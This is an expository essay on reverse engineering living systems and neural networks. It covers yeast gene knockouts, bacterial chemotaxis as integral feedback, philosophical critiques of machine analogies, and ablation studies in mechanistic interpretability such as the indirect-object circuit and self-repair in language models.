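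Two knockout mutations that eliminate the same protein can have different effects because one of them leaves behind faulty messenger RNA. The difference reflects how the cell responds to that RNA, not what the protein does.

### Genes that matter only in some conditions

A gene can also seem useless because the organism doesn't need it in laboratory conditions. Yeast needs the amino acid histidine to grow. Deleting a gene for making histidine stops growth in a medium that lacks it, but has little effect when the medium contains it, even though no other gene compensates for the loss.

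In *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (2008), Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues ran 1,144 tests on collections of yeast deletion strains, measuring how well each strain grew under different chemicals and environmental stresses. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. Most yeast genes had seemed useless largely because the strains had been grown in rich medium.

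The 97% needs some care, because running many tests creates many chances for a false alarm. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a gene that never matters has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 tests. If the chance per test is one in a million, that falls to 0.1%. The total therefore depends heavily on how strict the threshold is, and a gene's effect is more convincing if it recurs in a repeat test or a related condition. A growth effect also doesn't show what the gene does. If a strain grows badly when exposed to a drug, the missing gene might repair the damage the drug causes, pump the drug out of the cell, or keep the cell healthy more generally.

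Comparing how thousands of yeast strains grow can help researchers work out what a gene does or how a drug acts. *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function* (Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues, 2010) used growth data for both purposes. Yeast can carry two copies of each gene, and a strain with only one copy of a gene often makes less of the corresponding protein. If a drug works by blocking that protein, a smaller dose should be enough to harm the strain. To find the drug's target, researchers grow all the one-copy strains with the drug and look for those that become unusually sensitive. *Utilizing yeast chemogenomic profiles for the prediction of pharmacogenomic associations in humans* describes how such screens have identified drugs' targets and some of their unintended targets.

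A second method uses strains that lack a gene. Blocking a protein with a drug should have much the same effect as deleting its gene, so the strains that do badly with the drug should also do badly when researchers delete the target's gene from them. One study tested 12 drugs by comparing each drug's list of sensitive strains with the lists for known gene deletions. A single sensitive strain would have been as hard to interpret as the removal of a single transistor from the 6502. A match between whole lists is more informative because the researchers knew in advance which strains should be sensitive to a drug acting on a given protein, and most other explanations would imply a different list.

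## Explaining undesigned systems as if they had been designed

The yeast researchers could match a drug to its target because they knew in advance what pattern to look for. Engineers who take apart a competitor's product have a similar advantage, because they can assume that somebody put each part there for a reason, and the reason is a clue to what the part does. If a wire is thicker than a small current requires, it probably carries a large one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that scientists could reason about organisms and minds in the same way, although nobody designed them. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he describes reverse engineering as interpreting an artefact "by an analysis of the design considerations that must have governed its creation".

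Software engineers often use the term "reverse engineering" more loosely than Dennett does. According to Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, an influential definition requires only identifying a system's components, working out how they are related and describing the system more abstractly. Almost any science of complex systems does that. Dennett also assumes that the parts make sense as a solution to a problem, and he admits that a reverse engineer couldn't start without this assumption. He thinks natural selection justifies it, because selection preserves variants that work.

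Dennett thought that evolution differs from engineers in how it handles side effects. Engineers try to prevent unforeseen side effects by giving each part one job and insulating it from the others. Evolution has no foresight, so it produces arrangements full of side effects and keeps the few that happen to help. A single part may therefore end up with several functions. In Thompson's evolved electronic circuit, for example, cells with no connection to the output still affected how the circuit worked.

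### How a bacterium returns to its resting state

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is one of the best examples of Dennett's approach. It swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it tends to keep moving towards the source. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis. If an experimenter raises the concentration everywhere at once and keeps it there, the bacterium tumbles less often at first but returns to its original rate within minutes. This return, called exact adaptation, leaves it ready to detect a further rise.

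Engineers have a standard solution to this kind of problem. Suppose a car's cruise control presses the accelerator in proportion to how far the speed has fallen below the target. On a long hill the car will settle at a speed slightly below the target, because the controller needs some error to keep the pedal down. The solution is to let the correction build up for as long as any error remains, which engineers call integral feedback. In its simplest form,

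y = u − m

dm/dt = k(y − y*)

where u is the input, m is the correction, y is the output, y* is the set point (the value that the output should have) and k is a positive constant. At a steady state m has stopped changing, so k(y − y*) = 0 and y = y*. The input has dropped out of the answer, and the correction has settled at u − y*.

The output also has to reach that steady state. If u is constant, dy/dt = −dm/dt = −k(y − y*), so the gap between the output and the set point shrinks exponentially. Suppose the set point is 10, the input is 15 and the correction is 5. If the input jumps to 20, the output jumps to 15. The correction then rises to 10, which brings the output back to 10. Doubling k halves the time this takes without changing the final output.

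Adding a slow leak to the correction removes exact adaptation. If dm/dt = k(y − y*) − λm, the output settles at (ky* + λu)/(k + λ), which depends on the input. With λ at a tenth of k, the output would settle at about 10.5 before the jump and 10.9 after it. Exact adaptation is therefore a reason to expect a correction that builds up without a leak.

In the bacterium, receptors on the surface control an enzyme whose activity makes tumbles more likely. Attractant lowers the activity, and small chemical tags called methyl groups, which cells attach to the receptors, raise it again. A protein called CheR adds the tags and another, CheB, removes them. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (1997), Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model in which CheR works at a constant rate while CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In simplified form, if M is the number of tags and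 a is the activity,

dM/dt = r − ba

where r is the rate at which CheR adds tags and b measures how fast CheB removes them. The signs are the reverse of those in the first example, but the argument is the same. The number of tags stops changing only when a = r/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. Other models could also produce exact adaptation, but some did so only if their constants had carefully chosen values. In Barkai and Leibler's model, it follows from the arrangement.

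The model predicts that giving a bacterium more CheR, which increases r, will change its resting activity, r/b. It will also speed up recovery from a large dose of attractant, because the receptors will regain their tags faster. But the bacterium will still return exactly to its new resting activity. Uri Alon and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this by making bacteria produce different amounts of the proteins, including up to about 50 times the normal amount of CheR. The resting rate of tumbling and the recovery time varied widely, but the precision of adaptation hardly changed.

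Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues then showed, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback. They also argued that any system that adapts exactly, and keeps doing so when its constants change, must contain some form of integral feedback. This is a stronger result than finding one model that fits, because it rules out models without integral feedback. But it doesn't identify the molecules. *Bacillus subtilis*, a distantly related bacterium, appears to use the same control strategy with many of the same proteins connected differently.

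The account has limits. *E. coli* adapts less precisely to the amino acid serine than to aspartate. Receptors also have a limited number of places for tags, so the correction can't grow indefinitely. In the first example, if m could not exceed 8, an input of 20 would leave the output at 12. An investigator who understands the feedback knows to look for a failure at high concentrations.

Knockouts alone would have been a poor guide to what CheR and CheB do. *E. coli* hardly ever tumbles without CheR and tumbles almost constantly without CheB. From these results alone, someone might call CheR a tumble promoter and CheB a tumble suppressor, much as Gregory's imaginary investigator called a radio part a howl suppressor. Together, the two proteins return signaling activity to its resting level after the surroundings change. To see this, an experimenter has to change the surroundings and watch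 how the bacteria respond over time.

Chemotaxis also supports Lazebnik's plea for engineering language, although control theory was not much use until biologists had spent decades identifying the proteins. It gives weaker support to Dennett's assumption that parts exist for good reasons. Yi and colleagues argue only from the fact that adaptation is exact and robust, so their argument would hold even if exact adaptation were no use to the bacterium.

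### Looking for familiar circuits

Alon's group relied more directly on a comparison with designed systems in its later work on how *E. coli*'s genes switch one another on and off. The philosopher Sara Green writes in *When one model is not enough* that the group guessed cells might reuse small circuits, as electronic engineers reuse amplifiers and filters. The group drew the known interactions as a network and compared it with 1,000 randomised networks. Patterns that appeared more often in the bacterium's network than chance would predict became known as network motifs.

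In one motif, gene X switches on gene Z directly and also switches on gene Y, which helps switch on Z. Suppose Z needs both X and Y, and Y's product takes ten minutes to build up. A five-minute burst of X then has no effect on Z, while a 30-minute burst switches Z on for the last 20 minutes. The circuit does not respond to brief signals, which could keep the cell from reacting to a passing trace of a nutrient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* (2017), mathematical analysis suggested this function, and experiments on living bacteria confirmed it.

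The wiring diagram alone was not enough to predict the function, because the same diagram can describe circuits with different effects. If either X or Y can switch on Z by itself, Z comes on immediately and stays on for a while after X stops, because Y's product takes time to disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some biologists and philosophers distrust inferences from wiring to function for related reasons, and want more attention to the rest of the network and to how it changes over time. Alon's group learned where to look from the comparison with electronics, but needed experiments to establish what the circuits did.

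### Where the comparison with machines goes wrong

Some critics think that comparing organisms with machines is misleading even when it produces a good guess. Boudry and Pigliucci (2013), in *The mismeasure of machine*, point out that evolution can't start from scratch, so it modifies whatever is already there. The nerve to a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and runs back up, a detour of about 15 feet. An investigator who assumed that the route had a purpose could spend years looking for that purpose. The better explanation is historical, since the route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors and grew longer as necks did.

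Engineering comparisons can also make an organism's method look more sophisticated than it is. According to Boudry and Pigliucci, people catch a ball by watching it and adjusting their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This takes them to the right place without their knowing in advance where that is. An engineering comparison might suggest that they calculate the ball's path, which would require its speed, angle and spin as well as the wind. But baseball players are poor at predicting where a ball will land if they have to stand still.

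This is a good example of a wrong guess, but it doesn't show that engineering ideas are the wrong tool. Running to keep an angle constant is a form of feedback control, which an engineer might well have suggested. The mistake was to choose a design because it would solve the problem, without checking whether a simpler one would too. Asking the players to stand still distinguishes the two designs, because only a player who calculates the path should still be able to tell where the ball will land. Boudry and Pigliucci themselves accept that engineering analogies help generate hypotheses. For example, if an animal falls short of the best possible design, biologists can ask what trade-off or constraint they have overlooked.

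Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, calls the practice of treating organisms as if someone had designed them the artefact model. In *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004) he argues that the comparison can be illuminating but also discusses its pitfalls. One difficulty is that biologists often start with a trait and have to infer what problem it solves, whereas engineers usually know the problem before they design the device. It is easy to invent a problem that fits the trait. Darwin's example was the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull, which help the head pass through the birth canal. They look like a solution to the problem of birth, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have them too.

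Human artefacts can also be badly made, and Boudry and Pigliucci mention a reply to Dennett along these lines. Archaeologists can often interpret a damaged or clumsy device by considering what its maker plausibly intended, without assuming that the design was ideal. This makes reverse engineering more reliable for artefacts than for organisms, which had no maker with intentions.

Daniel Nicholson goes further in *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013). A machine serves purposes outside itself, usually those of the people who make and use it, while an organism's activities serve to maintain the organism itself. People build a machine's parts and then assemble them, but an organism's parts develop together and constantly produce and replace one another. Nicholson concludes that the machine comparison fails as a theory of what organisms are, though he agrees that it can be valuable for investigating them.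 Yi and colleagues could therefore be right about the feedback in chemotaxis even if a bacterium differs from a machine in every way he lists.

### Parts and levels that won't separate

Other objections don't depend on comparing organisms with machines. Boudry and Pigliucci argue that a genome isn't a blueprint, because there is no simple correspondence between genes and traits. One gene can affect many traits, and its effect on a trait can depend on other genes. They say that even for RNA molecules and some proteins, researchers could find out how sequences relate to functions only by measuring the relation exhaustively. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to change one trait by replacing one gene, and it is also a problem for a geneticist who deletes a gene without thinking about design.

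In *Universality, complexity and the praxis of biology*, Braun and Marom draw on experiments with populations of microbes and neurons. They describe a two-way degeneracy between small and large scales, in which many microscopic arrangements can correspond to the same overall behaviour and one microscopic arrangement can correspond to many behaviours. They also argue that processes at different levels change on overlapping timescales, so researchers cannot treat one level as fixed while studying another. They call themselves reductionists but criticise what they call naive reductionism.

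The chemotaxis account shows why their point about timescales matters. The enzyme responds to attractant in less than a second, the tags change over seconds to minutes, and the amounts of CheR and CheB usually change even more slowly. An investigator can therefore treat r and b as constants during one test. If the amount of CheR changed as fast as the tags, the resting activity r/b would change while the bacterium was adapting to it, and a failure to return to the original rate would be weak evidence about the feedback.

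Green (2015), in *Can biological complexity be reverse engineered?*, divides the difficulty into two underdetermination problems, in which the evidence fits more than one explanation. The synchronic problem arises when low-level processes and the capacities of the whole system have a many-to-many relation at a single time. The diachronic problem arises when that relation changes, so an explanation that was once right may no longer be. Green takes both problems seriously and supports Braun and Marom's call for approaches that study changing systems as wholes. But she objects to equating reverse engineering with naive reductionism, because a "design principle" need not specify parts with fixed jobs, and reverse engineering is compatible with treating an organism as something that changes.

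Integral feedback is a good candidate for a principle of this broader kind. It describes how quantities must depend on one another but leaves open which molecules are responsible, so *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* can both be examples of it despite differences in their wiring. This also limits what Green's reply achieves. An investigator who found exact adaptation in a third bacterium could reasonably expect integral feedback, but would still face the synchronic problem in identifying which proteins provide it.

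Miłkowski gives a similar answer to the claim that evolved brains are too complex to take apart. That claim assumes that reverse engineers must treat what the whole does as the sum of what its parts do. But Bechtel and Richardson, who described decomposition in detail, regard systems whose parts add up this way as an extreme case.

*The Sum of the Parts* (Gross and Green, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of reductionism, which helps to sort out these criticisms. Modular reductionism is the idea that investigators can study each part of a system as if it were isolated, because interactions between parts are negligible compared with those inside them. Bottom-up reductionism is the idea that large-scale causes are only combinations of small-scale causes. Someone can hold either view without the other, and neither involves a designer.

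The giraffe's nerve, the catching of a ball, Lewens's worry about invented problems and Nicholson's account of purpose all count against the analogy with designed things, and would do so even if an organism's parts were perfectly separable. The tangled relation between genes and traits and the many-to-many relations that Braun and Marom describe are objections to modularity, and some of them also count against working from the bottom up. They would also apply to a designed system whose designer had let every part interfere with every other. Overlapping timescales can also prevent an investigator from working out how a system works, even when its parts are easy to tell apart.

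Researchers can partly check the assumption of modularity by putting the parts back together. Gross and Green discuss a computer model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* that combines models of cellular processes which biologists had studied separately. If the combined model behaves differently from the cell, one of the separate models may be wrong, or the processes may interact in ways that biologists missed by studying them separately. Gross and Green warn that without such checks, biologists' picture of how living things are organised could be partly a product of their own methods.

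### Networks with a designed architecture

Neural networks are an awkward case because people design only part of them. Engineers choose the architecture (the layers, their connections and the calculation each unit performs), the training data and the score that training is meant to improve. But training sets the weights, and so determines most of what an investigator wants to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that neural networks are grown rather than built. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal mechanisms that cause it.

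An early and influential analogy compares interpreting a neural network to decompiling a computer program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and separate functions. A compiler translates it into processor instructions and usually discards the names. Someone who has only those instructions may try to reconstruct readable code. Chris Olah developed the comparison in a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the program's memory. The task is to work out which variables the program uses and where it stores them.

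An experimenter with complete access to a network still has to find its variables, which may not correspond to single neurons. Suppose a network represents two quantities, p and q, but one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Later layers can recover p as half the sum of the two activations and q as half their difference. Setting the first neuron to zero would make them compute p as 1 and q as −1, so both would be wrong. An experimenter who treated each neuron as a variable might conclude that the network had mixed p and q beyond recovery, even though the intact network can recover both exactly.

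Decompilers have an advantage over interpretability researchers because somebody wrote the original program in a readable form, probably following familiar conventions. A trained network never had source code. Its weights may implement something a programmer would recognise, but training does not require this.

Some researchers now prefer a comparison with biology. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compares training to evolution, as a simple process that can produce intricate mechanisms, and the team's tools to a microscope. This comparison avoids suggesting that the model contains a hidden program to be recovered. It also implies that researchers should expect redundancy, parts with several functions, and mechanisms that make sense only when one knows how they arose.

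Some difficulties in biology matter less for neural networks. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so Green's diachronic problem mostly disappears for a finished model and returns only when developers train it further. The worry about invented problems is also milder, since developers know what score training was meant to improve. But knowing the score doesn't explain why a particular component exists, because some components may be by-products of others that improved the score. Nicholson's objection hardly applies, because people build networks for their own purposes and a network does not produce and replace its own parts.

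In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues borrowed from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them. The theory began as an account of consciousness, but it also describes a type of organisation that investigators can look for in a network without deciding whether it is conscious.

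That many parts of a language model can use the same information would be weak evidence for such a workspace. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a set of numbers that later layers read, so the architecture already provides a shared channel. A limit on which information is widely used would be stronger evidence, because training would have had to produce it. If such a limit exists, changing information inside the workspace should affect many tasks, while changing information outside it should affect only a few. An outside theory is useful here for the same reason control theory was useful in chemotaxis, provided it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

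### Is there an explanation inside to extract?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. Researchers break the network into components, propose a description of what each one does, and test that description. These steps don't require Dennett's assumption that the parts are there for good reasons, but researchers already assume modularity when they choose the components. In chemotaxis, biologists knew the proteins and had a precise behaviour to explain before anyone proposed feedback as the explanation. Interpretability researchers often have to find the parts and their functions at the same time.

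The choice of components also depends on theory. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using one commits researchers to the view that only a few features are active at a time and that their contributions add together. The method is therefore less neutral than it can look. If a network doesn't work that way, the method may still produce a tidy list of features.

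They nevertheless think there is something definite for researchers to find. According to what they call the Explanatory View, a network that has learned to handle new examples contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the computations that lead from input to output and the learned representations those computations use. They call a proposed explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer; predicting the same output is not enough.

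Two programs can compute the same function through different steps. For example, one program computes 3(x + y) by adding first, and another computes 3x + 3y by multiplying first. Given x = 2 and y = 5, both return 21, but the first produces 7 along the way, while the second produces 6 and 15. If a network adds first, only the first program faithfully explains how it reaches 21, and comparing outputs alone cannot show this.

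An explanation must do more than match the network's intermediate steps, since an exact copy of the network would match them perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. They add that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. These requirements are sensible, but they complicate the idea of extracting an explanation from a network. The network may contain all its computations, but the investigator chooses which details to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's idealised internal explanation is unique, but formal results on rival explanations cast doubt on this claim.

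Their definition of mechanistic interpretability also leaves out much of what Dennett meant by reverse engineering. An explanation must be about the model itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that really exist in the model, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. They contrast this with explaining something by its purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. Yet they also want to explain networks at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the goal of a calculation and why it is appropriate. In practice, it may be hard to avoid describing what a component is for, if only as a hypothesis about which causes to trace.

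Other philosophers doubt that there is much to recover. Boudry and Pigliucci wrote in 2013 that researchers who open up a trained network often can't reconstruct its logic because it has no transparent logic, only a history of trial and error from a usually random starting point. But trial and error can produce an intelligible mechanism. Chemotaxis evolved that way, and two short equations largely capture how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite networks that appear to have learned genuine algorithms, but accept that others memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network has an intelligible logic, and the answer may differ between two behaviours of the same network.

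Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, object to reverse engineering as a method for studying minds, and especially to the way researchers compare neural networks with brains. They use Europeans' attempts to reproduce Chinese porcelain to show what is wrong with judging success by resemblance. After centuries of attempts, Europeans produced several materials with similar properties, including bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. Bone china was a successful substitute, but anyone who concluded from the resemblance that Chinese porcelain had the same recipe would have been wrong.

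Guest and colleagues argue that reverse engineering a computer is different from reverse engineering porcelain, but that researchers who regard the mind as a computer often use the standards appropriate to porcelain. These researchers look for correlations between a network's activity and a brain's, as if comparing two samples of a substance. An example from Miłkowski shows why this is risky. The IBM 709 used vacuum tubes and the IBM 7090 used transistors, yet the two could run the same software, so comparing their electronics would have revealed little about what they had in common. Similar activity doesn't guarantee the same computation either, as the brainlike rhythms in the 6502 showed.

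Guest and colleagues also claim that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of things that nobody engineered. This is true almost by definition if reverse engineering means recovering the know-how behind a human-made artefact, which they give as the term's original sense. The mathematics of engineering can still help explain such things, as it did with chemotaxis. The claim is most useful as a warning about neural networks. A company's engineers may know everything about how they trained a model but nothing about the algorithms it learned, in which case there is no know-how about those algorithms to recover.

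Even a faithful explanation might be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and no one can translate it into human terms. They propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems like these or, in its stronger form, all of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, though they think interpretability research depends on at least the weaker one. The conjecture would also be hard to refute by experience, because a network that nobody has explained might contain alien concepts or might be explainable with a better choice of parts.

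## Removing parts of a language model

Researchers often try to find which components a language model uses by removing some and seeing what the model can no longer do. Later layers calculate with a component's output, so the experimenter has to replace that output rather than simply delete it. Whether the component then looks essential or unnecessary can depend on the replacement.

### Filling the gap

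Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, usually one chosen at random.

Suppose a component always outputs a number between 9 and 11, and 10 on average. Setting the output to zero changes it by about 10, while setting it to its mean changes it by at most 1, and resampling it by at most 2. If a later unit works only when it receives at least 5, zero ablation switches that unit off and makes the component look essential, while mean and resample ablation leave the unit on. The later unit does depend on receiving a large enough number, but a constant could have supplied it.

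The methods also give different results when the variation in a component's output matters. Suppose the component outputs 11 if the right answer is "yes" and 9 if it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. Later layers subtract 10 and answer "yes" if the result is positive. Mean ablation makes the result 0 on every question, so the model favors neither answer. Resampling leaves the result unchanged half the time and reverses it the other half. Zero ablation makes it −10, so the model answers "no" to every question, ten times as strongly as it normally would. An experimenter who used zero ablation and tested only questions whose answer is "no" might conclude that the model works better without the component.

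Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, object more generally that ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Training never prepared the network for such states, so it may behave erratically in them. The problem is worst with zero ablation but applies to all three methods. In the yes-or-no example, the mean is 10, a value the component never outputs. Resampling supplies a natural value, but it may conflict with the rest of the network, as when one component carries information about Paris while the others are processing a sentence about Mary. A drop in performance may therefore come from an ill-fitting substitute as well as from the loss of the component.

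To check whether removing a part does harm because of what that part computed, one can disturb the network just as much without removing anything in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for a vision model. Its controls disturb the network at the same position and by the same amount as ablating a block, but are unrelated to what the block computed. If a control does as much harm as the ablation, the harm shows only that the network is sensitive to disturbance at that point.

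### A circuit for finishing a sentence

In the best-known ablation study of a language model, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small was already an old and modest model, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, but it did this task well. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and the team used this difference to measure performance.

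They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected the margin directly and then for heads that affected those. The resulting circuit, the subset of components said to carry out the behaviour, had 26 heads. Some detect that a name, here John, has already appeared. Three "name movers" copy a name to the output, and other heads steer them away from the repeated name so that they copy the remaining one. In a separate test of copying, the team simulated a name mover reading a name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the "negative name movers", lower the score of the name they read. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

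The team tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it except the blocks that process each token separately, which they left intact throughout. Zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. Averages from the original sentences would have kept too much information, including the fact that one name appears twice.

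The circuit had to pass three tests. The faithfulness test measures whether it performs like the whole model, and it reached 87% of the model's margin. The minimality test checks whether every head contributes, and each one did, though some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original size. The completeness test checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. It is meant to detect redundancy, since a researcher who has found only one of two interchangeable circuits will still get a perfect score for faithfulness.

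The circuit passed the completeness test when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. A simpler circuit, without the negative name movers and some other heads, was closer to the whole model on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but its incompleteness was easier to show. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

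Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model rated John as more likely than Mary 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, the control makes this better evidence than the 87%, because it shows that the error depends on which name is repeated and not merely on the added length.

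### The backup heads

Most surprisingly, ablating all three name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed mainly responsible for writing the answer. After the ablation, other heads had a larger direct influence on the output. The team picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers.

"Backup" suggests a part that is inactive until needed, like part B in the simplest case of redundancy. Most of these heads do not fit that description well. In the undamaged model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, and two others copied both names equally. The team guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them.

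Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the backups again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The team then tried to find the backups without being told which heads they were. They measured how much ablating each head changed the output, first with the name movers present and then with them missing, and ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. The ranking put a documented backup above another head in 94% of such pairs, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

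Gong and colleagues tested whether any serious damage would make those heads look important by removing other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage they did. The ranking then put the backups higher only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they removed the name movers but held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond, the margin fell sharply. The compensation therefore depends on those heads changing what they do, and on which heads are missing. Adding the heads to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remains. The method also has to start from a known set of main heads.

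### How much the rest of the network makes up

Wang and colleagues found compensation in one small model on one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

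McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that use its output. The difference between the two effects is the amount the rest of the network compensates. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has made up 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

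In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of the compensation came from attention heads in a later layer, which contributed more after the ablation. For example, when the heads of layer 18 were ablated, those of layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score and now reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues go too far in saying that they disproved the earlier guess, because dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

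Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text, with a million tokens for many of the tests. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but incompletely and erratically. For the same head, a model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain the compensation.

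One known mechanism that partly compensates for removing a head is normalisation. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the numbers accumulated from all the layers by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Without that head the score would be 9.5, but if the divisor falls by about 2%, the score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

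Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's lost direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat this as a rough indication, because the ratio is unstable and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the total compensation, but the two shares are equal only if the network compensates for the whole loss. The results also depend on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small model, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right token even though the head had been helping.

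They also traced part of the compensation to individual units that normally oppose an earlier component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating it also removes the subtraction, so its total effect is only 0.3. A few units often accounted for much of this compensation, but which units they were varied by prompt. For the head they studied most closely, no unit was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

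### Is it repair?

"Repair" suggests a response to damage, but it is unclear why a network would have one. Nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so McGrath and colleagues remark that robustness to ablation looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture, without direct evidence, that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that still work when this happens.

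Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. After finding the effect of normalisation, they suggested that much of the compensation might be a by-product of something else, perhaps of each layer improving on the answer so far. Several heads might then be able to move a name, but the earliest usually does it and leaves nothing for the others to do. If an experimenter removes that head, the name still needs moving when the calculation reaches the next one, which can then move it. In support of this, some backup heads move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on the indirect-object task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But some basic kinds of head seem to have no replacements, so the idea can't apply to the whole network.

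Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the usual experiments cannot distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that was always counteracting the main signal. Suppose a later part contributes 0 to the right answer when the main signal is at full strength and 0.4 when the signal is gone. It might be a switch that stays off until the signal has almost disappeared, or a counterweight that contributes 0.4 minus 0.4 times the signal's strength. Removing the signal completely gives 0.4 in both cases. Halving it distinguishes them, because the switch then contributes 0 and the counterweight contributes 0.2.

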